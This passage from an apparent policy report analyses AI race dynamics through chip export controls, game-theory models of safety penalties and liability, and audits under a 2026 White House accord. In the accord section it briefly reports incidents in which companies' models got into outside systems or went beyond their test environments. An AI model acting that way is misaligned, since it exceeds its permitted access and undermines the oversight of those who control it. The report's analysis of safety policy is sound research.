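Labs' plans may be better evidence of the controls' effects than benchmarks are. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all access to overseas computing, people familiar with the matter told The Business Times. The delay would be shorter if Chinese-made chips could readily replace rented American ones. Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, and the new computing limits could push the release into 2027.

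Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and the one on Moonshot is a forecast about a complete cut-off. Part of Z.ai's delay also came from safeguards against distillation, so the slowdown should not be attributed to the chip controls alone. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the chip controls and the safeguards as simultaneous pressures.

### What a seven-month lag implies

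A rough calculation can connect the compute gap with the lag (own model, which leaves out many causes of progress). Let *k* be the leader's compute divided by the laggard's, and let *q* be the laggard's efficiency divided by the leader's. Suppose that capability depends on effective compute, meaning compute multiplied by efficiency, and that the leader's effective compute grows *g*-fold each year. The laggard is then at the level the leader reached *L* years ago, where

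*L* = ln(*k*/*q*) / ln(*g*).

Pilz and colleagues estimate that training compute grows 4.1-fold a year and that the US has about five times as much compute as China. The growth of *g* also depends on how fast methods improve. The table shows the expected lag if Chinese and American labs were equally efficient, and how much more efficient Chinese labs would have to be to trail by only seven months.

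| Yearly improvement in methods | Expected lag with equal efficiency | Chinese advantage implied by a seven-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7 months | 2.2 times |
| Twofold | 9.2 months | 1.5 times |
| Threefold | 7.7 months | 1.2 times |

If methods barely improve on their own, a seven-month lag implies that Chinese labs have become more than twice as efficient as their rivals, and the controls would be a natural explanation. If methods improve threefold a year, close to the rate at which costs fell before 2022, the same lag implies almost no efficiency advantage. Even at that rate, however, a compute ratio of ten raises the implied advantage to 2.3 times. The lag is therefore consistent with either a large reaction to the controls or almost none. Better estimates of compute and ordinary progress would do more to show which is right than another count of papers.

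The formula also implies that a control that halves the laggard's compute has no effect on the lag if the laggard doubles its relative efficiency. Evidence from China has not so far established an efficiency gain of that size. Liu and colleagues' 49 per cent increase is in research spending, which seldom yields results in exact proportion to its cost. But even if efficiency rises by only half, the control achieves only about 40 per cent of the lag that a fixed-efficiency model predicts (own calculation).

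The controls could also backfire if they lead to discoveries that Chinese labs then publish. Suppose that scarcity leads a Chinese lab to double its efficiency, and the leader adopts the method. Their relative efficiency returns to where it was, and so does the lag. But both now have twice the effective compute, and with threefold yearly progress in methods the frontier arrives 3.3 months sooner (own calculation). In a model like Fudenberg and Koh's, where safety research advances at a fixed rate, that leaves less time for safety research. This outcome requires a discovery that the leader would not have made itself, and OpenAI's success with gpt-oss-120b suggests that American labs make many of the same discoveries unaided.

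Researchers could use the remote-access rule to measure the reaction. If each major release takes a fixed amount of computing, Moonshot's forecast that the interval between its releases will double implies that it will lose half its compute. A loss of that size across Chinese labs, with nothing else changed, should increase their lag by between 3.3 months (if methods improve threefold a year) and 5.9 months (if methods do not improve). A smaller increase would suggest that the labs had found substitutes. Researchers will need to separate the rule's effect from that of the safeguards against distillation, because both are slowing Chinese labs at the same time.

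## Penalties for unsafe development

A government can punish a lab for neglecting safety, through fines or liability for damage, instead of restricting what it can buy. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) asked in *To regulate or not* when a race needs such rules. They used evolutionary game theory, in which players copy others who are doing well rather than calculate their best move.

### A race in which labs copy success

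Two developers race towards a prize *B*. A safe developer pays a cost each round and moves at speed 1, so it needs *W* rounds to finish. An unsafe one pays nothing and moves at a higher speed *s*, so it needs only *W*/*s* rounds. The two also share each round's income from products in proportion to their speeds. A developer that never takes precautions has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned, and one that skips them half the time has half that risk. In each round, an unsafe developer also has a fixed chance of being found out and losing that round's income.

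The players belong to a population, usually of 100. Some are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some start safe and then copy their opponent's last move. From time to time, a player compares its payoff with another's and adopts the other's strategy with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*βd*)), where *d* is the other's payoff minus its own and *β* is the strength of imitation. Han and colleagues calculate how often each strategy prevails in the long run.

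In a short race the prize dwarfs the income from products, and two thresholds decide the outcome. Payoffs are averaged per round, so finishing early is an advantage. Two safe developers each get *B*/(2*W*) per round, and two unsafe ones get (1 − *p*)*sB*/(2*W*). Developers are therefore better off if everyone is safe when

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

Whether safety spreads is a separate matter. In a population split evenly between safe and unsafe players, a safe one shares the prize when it meets another safe one and gets nothing otherwise. An unsafe one wins the whole prize from a safe opponent and half of it from an unsafe one, if it avoids a setback. Safe players do better on average, and attract more imitators, only when

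*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

If cutting corners makes a developer 50 per cent faster, the thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Han and colleagues recommend regulation only between them, where developers would gain if they all acted safely but imitating one another leads them away from safety. Above 0.78, developers come to act safely without regulation. Below 0.33, they are better off taking risks, and a rule against doing so would do harm.

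In a very long race, product income matters more than the prize, and the advice can reverse. With the paper's usual values and no chance of being found out, developers are better off safe only when *p* exceeds 0.5. But players who copy their opponent's last move can hold out against unsafe ones once *p* exceeds 0.25 (own calculations from the paper's formulas). When *p* is between those values, Han and colleagues would encourage more risk-taking.

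This advice depends on measuring welfare as the developers' average payoff, which leaves out people outside the race, even if a setback would injure them. The lower threshold also depends on averaging payoffs per round. If developers cared about the size of the prize and not how soon they won it, they would be better off if everyone developed safely at any positive *p* in a short race, and regulation would be useful up to *p* = 0.67 (own calculation).

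### Sanctions between developers

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which safe developers can punish unsafe ones. After an unsafe move, the punisher slows the offender by a fixed amount and loses some speed itself. It might do this by reporting the offender to the authorities or refusing to work with it.

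If both developers lose the same amount of speed, *k*, and the race lasts many rounds but the prize still dominates the payoffs, the upper threshold falls from 1 − 1/(3*s*) to about 1 − 1/(3*s* − 2*k*) (this report's simplification of the paper's condition). For example, it falls from 0.78 to 0.60 when *s* is 1.5 and *k* is 1. A sanction large enough to halt both developers brings it down to the lower threshold, 0.33, so safety spreads wherever developers would benefit from it.

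Punishment can also suppress risk-taking that the model counts as beneficial. Rewards, which speed up a safe partner instead of slowing an unsafe one, avoid this in several of the cases studied. In the model, only safe developers can punish, and they can punish only unsafe ones. With a real complaints procedure, a careless lab could file complaints to delay a careful rival. The paper mentions cyber-attacks as one way to slow a competitor for bad reasons, but leaves such attacks out of the model.

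### What developers could change

Suppose *p* is 0.6 and *s* is 1.5, and the government introduces a penalty that raises *p* to 0.8. This is just above the threshold of 0.78, so safety should spread. The model holds *s* fixed, but a lab penalized for each violation has a reason to keep only the shortcuts that save the most time, so each unsafe round gains it more speed. If *s* rises to 1.67, the threshold reaches 0.8 and the penalty no longer works. With three developers, the upper threshold is 0.88, so a single new entrant would also be enough to make the penalty ineffective (own calculations).

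The chance of detection does not appear in either short-race threshold, because an unsafe developer that is caught loses only one round's income and can still win the prize. To deter unsafe development in a short race, inspection would have to reduce the developer's chance of winning the prize. Suppose that a developer caught at any point is disqualified, which affects payoffs in the same way as a setback. With *p* at 0.6, safety then spreads if the overall chance of detection is above 44 per cent. A regulator that expected to catch half of all unsafe developers would fall below that level if labs' concealment cut its detection rate by about a ninth (own calculations).

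The original model also assumes that any player can meet any other. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) ran the game on networks instead. A regular grid changed little, but networks in which a few players had many connections produced much less unsafe play and less need for regulation. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that a regulator could influence the whole population through a few participants. That suggestion depends on the structure of the network, which a penalty would change if it led well-connected firms to break off partnerships.

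### How people responded to the risk

Fernández Domingos and Han ran a version of this race with people recruited online. In each round, players earned 1 point each if both were safe and 2 each if both were unsafe. If only one was unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. The player furthest ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. Only winners and tied players faced the setback, so a player who finished behind kept a small sum however they had played.

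Of 471 recruits, 340 completed the experiment. The main regressions cover 2,888 decisions that 338 people made from the second round onwards. The last column of the table shows how much unsafe play the evolutionary model predicts when imitation is strong, as reported in *Humans Are More Diverse*.

| Maximum risk | People | Unsafe choices | Model with strong imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | 99.2% |
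| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 98.0% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | 1.9% |

According to the model, raising the risk from 60 to 90 per cent should have almost eliminated unsafe play. Among people, it made no detectable difference (*p* = 0.84). The group at 10 per cent risk did play unsafe more often, but this comparison is less reliable. Fernández Domingos and Han added that group after seeing the first results, and recruited it in a later wave. Sixty-nine per cent of its members were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the group at 60 per cent risk. The difference in unsafe play was barely significant in simple comparisons, and not significant in regressions that controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

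The model fits these results only if imitation is very weak. At the best-fitting value of *β*, 0.01, a player who meets someone 10 points better off has a 52.5 per cent chance of copying that person, which is close to chance (own calculation). Payoffs then have little influence on behaviour, so a penalty that works through payoffs has little effect too.

The opponent's last move predicted a player's next move better than the risk did. When a player had just been safe, the odds of an unsafe move next were about 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just been unsafe. In the preregistered type of regression, which lets each pair have its own general level of unsafe play, the ratio was 1.3 and narrowly missed significance (*p*-value 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect differences between pairs.

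The evidence on falling behind comes from exploratory analysis and is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In one regression, after both players had been safe, each extra step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of an unsafe choice. The association was not significant in another regression that left out the player's first move. But after both players had been unsafe, leaders were estimated to be slightly more likely to be unsafe again. Players fall behind by playing safe more often than their opponents, so these associations do not establish whether position affects choices.

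### A third course of action

Copying matters for penalties because it gives labs more strategies. In the two-lab game described earlier, where each lab had only two courses of action, a law that raised the maximum risk from 40 to 60 per cent made mutual safety an equilibrium. When Fernández Domingos and Han add their two copying strategies, one that starts safe and one that starts unsafe, always being safe is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels.

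Against a player who is always safe, the strategy that starts unsafe breaks the rules once and is safe from then on. It finishes half a step ahead and wins the prize with very little risk. Even at a maximum risk of 90 per cent, its expected payoff is about 97 points, compared with 59 for staying safe throughout. Players who start safe and then copy their opponent can deter this, but only if the maximum risk is above about 65 per cent (own calculations), so the law that raised it to 60 per cent would no longer be enough. This can happen without anyone inventing a new strategy in response to the law, if the adviser left out one that was already available.

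### A test of a change in the rules

Each participant played one race under one level of risk, and nobody could insure against the setback, hide an unsafe move or lobby for a lower risk. The experiment therefore compares people playing under different rules, but does not test how people respond when a rule changes or whether they would change one of the game's primitives if they could.

However, people's behaviour towards an opponent may change with the policy. Winners' and losers' rates of unsafe play were more closely correlated within pairs when the maximum risk was higher. If people copy each other more under a heavier penalty, an estimate of copying made under a lighter one would mislead an adviser considering an increase. But the stronger correlation could also have other causes, such as the different mix of people in each group.

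A better test would have each person play a series of races against new opponents, starting with a maximum risk of 40 per cent. Halfway through, the experimenter would announce a rise to 60 per cent for a randomly chosen half of the groups. Some of the players facing the higher risk could bring their own back down to 40 per cent by giving up a set number of points, either 10 or 20.

If players have only two courses of action and the risk is 40 per cent, racing against a safe rival is worth 73 points. A fee of 10 points reduces that to 63, still more than the 59 from mutual safety, but a fee of 20 reduces it to 53 (own calculations). A model that holds the risk at 60 per cent predicts the same behaviour under both fees. If players respond as Lucas's critique suggests, unsafe play should return only under the lower fee. The researchers would fit their model to the first half of the experiment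 and publish its predictions before the second. They could also tell one group that the rise would last only a few races, a small version of Lucas's temporary tax credit.

Such a test would need around 150 people in each condition to detect a difference as large as the one between the 10 and 60 per cent groups, and probably more because the choices of paired players are related (own calculation). It would also cover only the evasions the experimenter had thought to offer, whereas experts in a simulation game might come up with others.

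### Language models as players

*Humans Are More Diverse* put language models through the same race, but first checked whether one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could follow the game. The model recalled the rules correctly 97.4 per cent of the time and could look up the payoff of any single round. But it correctly worked out the state of the race after a move in only 22.2 per cent of tests, and the expected payoff in 16.7 per cent. Because it usually got the state of the race wrong, its choices are poor evidence about how anyone responds to falling behind.

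Its choices also changed with how the game was presented, even when the game itself stayed the same. In one test the researchers replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q and told the story of the race in several ways. Six of the stories led to different choices from a plain description when P meant safe, but none did when Q meant safe. In another test, a card showing the immediate consequences of each move raised unsafe play from 52.0 to 60.8 per cent, though the uncertainty ranges overlap.

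Seven other models played the two-player race, but the detailed check covered only Qwen, so it is less certain that the others understood the game. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 17 per cent of the time, people 56 per cent and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83 per cent. GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average at 54 per cent, but its play followed no single strong pattern, whereas people's depended mainly on the opponent's previous move. People also varied more. A clustering method found eleven common patterns of play across all the players, and all eleven occurred among the humans, while 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three. A researcher who replaced human participants with a language model could therefore find almost any effect of a penalty, depending on which model they chose.

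The paper says that models do not replace human participants. The models are an even weaker guide to how firms would behave, since firms have shareholders, lawyers and money at stake. Researchers could reasonably use them to look for loopholes in the rules of an experiment before paying people to take part.

### Making the winner pay

Liability penalizes harm instead of conduct. Tan (2025) asked in *The Suicide Region* how large liability would have to be to stop a race, and gave a new answer in the revised version, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In the model, two players decide when to deploy artificial general intelligence. Deployment costs *I*. With probability *π*, the system is safe and the first to deploy wins a prize *V*. Otherwise, each player loses *D*, regardless of who deployed it.

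In a winner-takes-all race, the leader expects *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I* and the follower −(1 − *π*)*D*. The cost of disaster cancels out, so leading is better whenever *V* exceeds *I*/*π*. For the two players together, deployment is worthwhile only when *V* exceeds [*I* + 2(1 − *π*)*D*]/*π*. A private liability *L*, which only the leader pays, raises the first threshold to

[*I* + (1 − *π*)*L*]/*π*.

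The two thresholds are equal when the liability *L* is 2*D*, where *D* is what each player loses in a disaster. This holds even in a winner-takes-all race. The figure includes only the two players' losses, so the liability would have to be higher if a disaster also harmed others.

Suppose that deployment costs 10, the system is 90 per cent likely to be safe, and a disaster costs each player 1,000. Without liability, a player deploys for any prize above 11, but the two players together benefit only if the prize exceeds 233. A liability of 2,000 raises the player's threshold to 233 as well. If the prize is worth 150, this liability deters deployment unless the leader can escape more than 37.5 per cent of it (own calculations).

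A company could do that through a thinly funded subsidiary. With only 100 in assets to lose, the subsidiary would face a threshold of 22 instead of 233 (own calculation). Insurance would preserve the deterrent only if the insurer could judge the system's safety and set the premium accordingly. A company could also ask for a legal limit on its liability, as the nuclear industry did. Since 1957, the United States has capped what nuclear operators must pay for an accident. A government that wants its own lab to win has a further reason to agree to a limit, because liability that binds only one side helps the other side win.

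Tan concedes that no company or state could post 2*D* as collateral if *D* is the cost of global ruin, but argues that a smaller liability still helps. The leader would have to place the money in escrow or a catastrophe bond before deployment, which would prevent it from moving its assets out of reach after an accident. It would lose the money if it released a system without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing went wrong.

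The deposit could also be much smaller than Tan's formula implies. The formula assumes that the leader pays only if the system proves unsafe. If the leader is certain to forfeit the deposit for an uncertified release, a deposit of 2(1 − *π*)*D* has the same effect. In the example, that is 200 instead of 2,000 (own calculation). But the penalty would then depend on certification, so a lab would gain by finding a lenient certifier, or by using the system internally and arguing that this was not deployment.

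Liability also has less effect on a lab that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. Such a lab expects that deploying first will prevent a more dangerous deployment, an effect Tan calls the "saviour premium". If it believes its system is 90 per cent likely to be safe and its rival's 85 per cent, a liability of 2,000 raises its threshold to 178 rather than 233 (own calculation).

Not every response would weaken the policy. Tan treats the rate at which safety research reduces the danger as fixed, but a lab facing a large liability has a reason to speed that research up. In the example, research that progressed 10 per cent faster would cut the chance of an unsafe system from 10 to 7.9 per cent over the same period (own calculation). *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a voluntary scheme in which the race would generate a fund to pay for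 faster safety research. But developers would need a reason to join, and those least worried about disaster would probably have the weakest one.

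## Safety audits under the White House Accord

Penalizing unsafe development requires detecting it, and governments often give that job to auditors. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which relies on audits and has no penalties. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that three of the companies had recently disclosed incidents in which their models got into outside systems or went beyond their test environments.

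Under the accord, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats
2. an internal team that checks that these controls work
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that also checks them
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

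The accord is voluntary and sets no limit on how fast companies develop AI. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. According to its text, it may later make sense to turn the four steps into law.

On 3 December the companies and the government agreed on the first dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. SpaceX appears in this list instead of xAI.

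| By | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engaged an outside auditor and published a timetable for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopted minimum standards for the controls and, if possible, had independent board members check that it is keeping to the accord |

There is no date by which the auditors must finish. Each company hires its own auditor, so it could choose a lenient one.

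### Why labs race in Gan's model

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* applies a race model to the accord and concludes that the accord will not slow the race. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose a fixed share of their compute to spend on capability research. Another 5 per cent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Compute doubles every six months whatever the labs do, so cutting the research share delays a lab less than one might expect. A lab that cuts its share from 50 to 25 per cent gets through the takeoff period in 22.1 months instead of 18.

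The hazard is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs, given that none has happened yet. Part of it comes from using a capable model, and part from training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety research accumulates knowledge that reduces both parts. A slower lab therefore knows more when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends more months exposed to the danger at that level.

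A catastrophe at any lab reduces every lab's payoff to zero. Otherwise, each lab keeps a business of fixed value and one of them wins a commercial prize. Each month that a lab arrives ahead of a rival multiplies its odds of winning the prize against that rival by e^κ, where κ is the contest sensitivity. If κ is zero, every lab has the same chance of winning. At Gan's value of 0.075, a lab that arrives a year ahead of two tied rivals wins 55 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three arrive together.

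How fast the labs go depends on what Gan calls the value of a month, *V*. This is the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard, meaning the monthly hazard added up over the whole takeoff period. Let *N* be the number of labs, *r* the monthly rate at which they discount the future, and π the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. Arriving a month earlier is worth *r* to a lab because it waits less, plus κ(*N* − 1)π/*N* because its odds improve. The extra hazard is *V*, but each lab's project accounts for only one *N*th of the industry's hazard, so the cost is *V*/*N*. The lab stops speeding up when the cost equals the gain. Multiplying both by *N* gives

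*V* = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

Gan calls the right-hand side the racing hurdle. With three labs, *r* at 0.25 per cent a month and π at one half, the hurdle is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 per cent a month. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers cumulative hazard by at least that much.

A common rule is a limit that binds every lab at once, so it doesn't change any lab's odds of winning. Whoever sets it also takes the whole hazard into account. The hurdle is then *r*, or 0.25 per cent, which is 33 times lower. The table shows the effect on speed and risk.

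| | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, prize awarded by lottery | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule maximises the labs' joint payoff. Counting the public's losses as well might make it stricter, while counting the benefits of advanced AI to consumers might make it looser.

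Removing the contest closes 91 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule if it is done first, but would close only 39 per cent if each lab already had to count all the hazard from its own research. The contest and the labs' failure to count the full hazard magnify each other's effects, because a lab that ignores two-thirds of the hazard needs only a small prize to make it hurry.

All these figures describe a scenario and are not estimates of the real risk. Gan takes the 18 months, the 75 per cent and the three companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In a second version, the risk at full speed is 25 per cent, and a common rule lowers it to 3.8 per cent.

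### Safer labs, faster labs

The accord does not change any term of the racing hurdle, so in the model it cannot slow the labs down. Gan assumes that audits lower risk by getting labs to do more safety research, and calculates what happens when every lab must raise its safety share. The fourth column below is this report's own calculation from the paper's formulas.

| Compute spent on safety | Compute spent on research when labs race | Risk when labs race | Risk if research had stayed at 50% | Risk under a common rule |
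|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75.0% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 65% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75.0% | 53.6% | 46% | 4.1% |

Labs respond to greater safety by racing faster. When safety research has already removed much of the danger ahead, another month of delay removes less. The value of that month drops below the racing hurdle, and the labs speed up until the two are equal again or they run out of compute, as they do in the last row. The faster pace cancels about a quarter of the reduction in risk.

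The common rule already gives 5.8 per cent at the lowest safety share, and it gives 4.1 per cent at the highest. Nearly all of its advantage comes from the limit on speed.

Audits might instead make safety research more productive, for example by finding weak methods early. If productivity rose by a quarter and the labs kept the same speed, risk would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. But the labs respond by speeding up, so risk falls only to 66 per cent. Audits could also lower productivity, if safety researchers had to spend their time preparing documents for auditors. If productivity fell by a quarter, labs would put 95 per cent of their compute into capability research, and risk would rise to 89 per cent.

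In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman made a similar argument about cars. American law had required manufacturers to fit seat belts and other safety devices, and engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20 per cent higher without them. Peltzman argued that drivers who felt safer drove less carefully, and he estimated that this cancelled almost all of the benefit. Some of his data suggested that fewer car occupants but more pedestrians died.

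Later evidence on ordinary drivers mostly points to a smaller effect. In a 2003 study of American seat belt laws, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that wearing belts reduced deaths overall, though by less than the government had assumed, and found no significant sign that it made people drive more carelessly. But Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit reported in 2007 that NASCAR drivers drove more recklessly as their cars became safer. The labs in Gan's model are like racing drivers, who may win a prize by speeding, rather than commuters, who gain only a few minutes. These studies make some offset among labs plausible, but they cannot confirm the model's figure of a quarter, which comes from its assumptions about how research turns into knowledge and danger.

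Whether the audits speed the labs up or slow them down also depends on how much compute the labs take away from customers. With 25 per cent of their compute on safety and 75 per cent on research, they have none left for customers. The model allows this because a lab's payoff does not include revenue from customers. If labs kept 45 per cent for customers, as at the start, the extra safety compute would have to come out of research. Research would fall to 30 per cent, and risk to about 36 per cent (own calculation). A real lab that needs the income would probably end up somewhere between these two cases.

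Labs could also appear to meet a higher safety target by relabelling capability work as safety work. If they report raising the safety share of compute from 5 to 25 per cent, but three-quarters of the increase is relabelled capability work, the true share is 10 per cent and the risk is 67.5 per cent instead of 53.6. The accord does not mention shares of compute. Its auditors have to assess whether a company's controls are working, and a company could pass without doing more safety research. Gan acknowledges that the model does not measure how well monitoring and oversight work.

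### A sensitivity fitted to an assumed speed

No one has measured κ, the strength of the contest. Gan assumes that racing labs put half of their compute into research and calculates the κ that would make them do so. At that speed, the value of a month is 8.3 per cent. Discounting and the neglect of other labs' losses together account for only 0.75 per cent, so the contest must account for the rest. Gan then holds κ fixed while raising the safety share.

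A parameter found this way also reflects every other reason a lab might have for hurrying. For example, labs might race because they think the danger is small. In the version where the risk at full speed is 25 per cent, the value of a month at the assumed speed is only 1.7 per cent, and κ is about 0.010 instead of 0.075 (own calculation). A year's head start then multiplies a lab's odds by 1.12 rather than 2.5. An observer who saw the labs spending half their compute on research could not tell which value of κ was right without knowing how dangerous the work was.

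The assumed speed determines only the product of κ and π, so Gan has to choose the prize's share of the total before calculating κ. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, or the risk at full speed is below about 11.8 per cent, no contest of this kind makes labs choose a research share of exactly 50 per cent, whatever the value of κ.

The results respond strongly to κ. The table collects cases from Gan's paper, all with safety at 5 per cent of compute.

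| Contest sensitivity | Compute spent on research | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Half the baseline | 8% | 49% |
| 19% below the baseline | 25% | 65.9% |
| Baseline (0.075) | 50% | 75% |
| 9% above the baseline | 75% | 79.3% |
| Twice the baseline | 95% | 81% |

Cutting κ by a fifth would therefore help slightly more than doubling the compute spent on safety. Cutting it by about 43 per cent would lower the risk to 53 per cent, roughly what Gan finds when every lab spends a quarter of its compute on safety (own calculation). Small rises in κ also matter, but past a certain point further rises make no difference because the labs have no more compute to use.

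Lucas's question is whether the accord would give anybody a reason to change κ. Labs cannot choose κ directly. It summarises how customers and investors treat a lab that arrives first, and the accord is meant to influence both groups.

### Would customers reward a good audit?

The accord calls on companies to develop AI in a way that "builds trust with customers and the public", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta gave customers' confidence as one of its aims, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). Jensen Huang of Nvidia said at the signing that "safety is how trust is earned", as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. If trust wins customers, it seems being early should matter less.

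This does not follow in Gan's model. Suppose we extend the model so that customers consider a lab's published audit as well as its arrival date. The lab's odds of winning are then proportional to exp(−κ*T* + *mA*), where *T* is the arrival date in months, *A* is the audit result and *m* is the weight customers give to it. If two labs have equally good audits, *mA* cancels out when we compare their odds, so a month's head start is worth as much as before. The same is true if customers won't buy anything until it has passed a three-month audit, because every lab then arrives three months later and the gaps between them don't change.

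Audits weaken the contest only if a lab that takes longer gets a better result. If each extra month improves the result by *a*, the net reward for arriving a month earlier falls from κ to κ − *ma*. To halve that reward, an extra year of care would have to improve the result enough to multiply a lab's odds against an otherwise equal rival by about 1.57 (own calculation).

A pass-or-fail audit is unlikely to give customers a reason to prefer a slower lab, because a fast lab may pass too. A public grade might, if it reflected how carefully a lab had developed its model and customers understood it. But the accord does not require companies to publish audit results, so customers may learn only that each lab has an auditor.

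Audits could even strengthen the contest. Some customers, such as banks and hospitals, may be wary of a new model and wait until others have tried it, which gives a slower lab time to catch up. A certificate issued on the day of release could persuade them to buy at once, so the first lab to release a model would win more of them. If that raised κ by 9 per cent and labs did no more safety research than before, the accord would increase the risk from 75 to 79.3 per cent.

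The break-even response depends on how much safety work the auditors get labs to do. If safety effort stays at 5 per cent of compute, any rise in κ makes the accord harmful in this model. Once labs actually put about 9 per cent into safety, no rise can make it harmful, because the risk stays slightly below the earlier 75 per cent even if they use all their remaining compute for capability research (own calculation).

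The companies have until the end of December 2026 to hire their auditors, so there is no evidence yet on how customers will react. Researchers could use sales data to test whether κ falls. If it does, customers should become slower to leave their current supplier when a rival releases a better model. Finding that customers prefer labs with good audits would not show that κ had fallen, since *m* can be large while κ stays the same. Researchers would also have to allow for changes in how far one model is ahead of another, because customers have more reason to switch when the gap is wide.

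### How many labs are racing

More labs raise the racing hurdle, because each one counts a smaller part of the total danger and has more rivals to take the prize from. With the prize worth three times the business each lab keeps, Gan finds the following:

| Labs | Racing hurdle, per month | Compute spent on research | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
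| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 81% |

Removing one of three labs, without giving its compute to the other two, lowers the risk about as much as raising safety's share of compute to 25 per cent.

The table assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given research share does not depend on the number of labs. If each new lab adds its own hazard instead, labs may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five.

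Five of the six companies that signed the accord develop frontier models; the sixth, Nvidia, mainly sells chips. If Gan had fitted the model to five labs, still assuming that they used half of their compute, κ would have been about 0.047 instead of 0.075 (own calculation). An adviser who used 0.075 for a market of five would conclude that labs were using almost all of their compute rather than the assumed half.

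An accord could also change the number of labs. Audits cost little for companies of this size, and a voluntary scheme does not bind newcomers that stay outside it. If Congress made the four layers compulsory, small labs would find them harder to afford, and fewer might enter. In Gan's model, having fewer labs could reduce risk more than the audits themselves.

### Publishing every finding at once

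Besides a common rule, the only policy that slows the race in Gan's model is for every lab to publish each finding about AI capabilities immediately. Gan calls this the ideal form of open source. Publishing audit results is different because they show how a lab manages danger, but not how to build its models.

If every finding reaches every lab immediately, the labs share one frontier and arrive together, so speed no longer improves any lab's odds. One lab's research now moves the whole industry forward by one *N*th as much as the same research by every lab would, and it adds one *N*th as much hazard. Each lab therefore weighs the full danger against the full benefit of arriving sooner, as it would if it were choosing a common rule for all of them. It stops where *V* equals *r*, and research falls to the coordinated pace of 0.06 per cent. Removing the contest but keeping the frontiers separate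 would lower research only to 0.33 per cent.

Gan notes that in practice labs release their research after a delay and keep some of it private, and that foreign rivals can read whatever is published. Even a short delay restores some of the competition between labs. If a lab publishes four months late while two rivals publish immediately, its chance of winning rises from 33 to about 40 per cent (own calculation).

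The result assumes that labs publish their findings, but the policy gives each lab a strong reason to stop. A lab that stops publishing can still use everything its rivals publish, along with its own secret findings. If the labs are at the coordinated pace and a private lead works as it does in the racing version of the model, a one-month lead raises a lab's expected payoff by about 2.75 per cent. The lab's share of the extra hazard lowers that payoff by less than 0.1 per cent (own calculation from Gan's formulas). Voluntary publication would therefore break down unless someone could detect and punish secrecy. Detecting secrecy is harder than auditing a lab's safety controls, because the inspector would have to establish that the lab had withheld nothing.

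Publication could also change two quantities the model holds fixed: the size of the prize and the growth of compute. Labs with identical technology would compete mainly on price, which would shrink the winner's profits. Investors pay for the growth of compute largely because they hope to back the winner. If they lost interest, compute might stop doubling every six months and the race could slow even further. But lower profits would also give the labs reason to lobby against the rule or move their research to a country without one.

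Labs currently seem most willing to publish when they have little lead to lose. The Chinese labs that release their weights trail the leading American labs, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored about ten points below GPT-5, which the company kept closed. Releasing weights also discloses less than Gan's ideal requires, since a developer can release a finished model without explaining how it was trained or what the developer has learned since.

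## An agreement among labs to slow down

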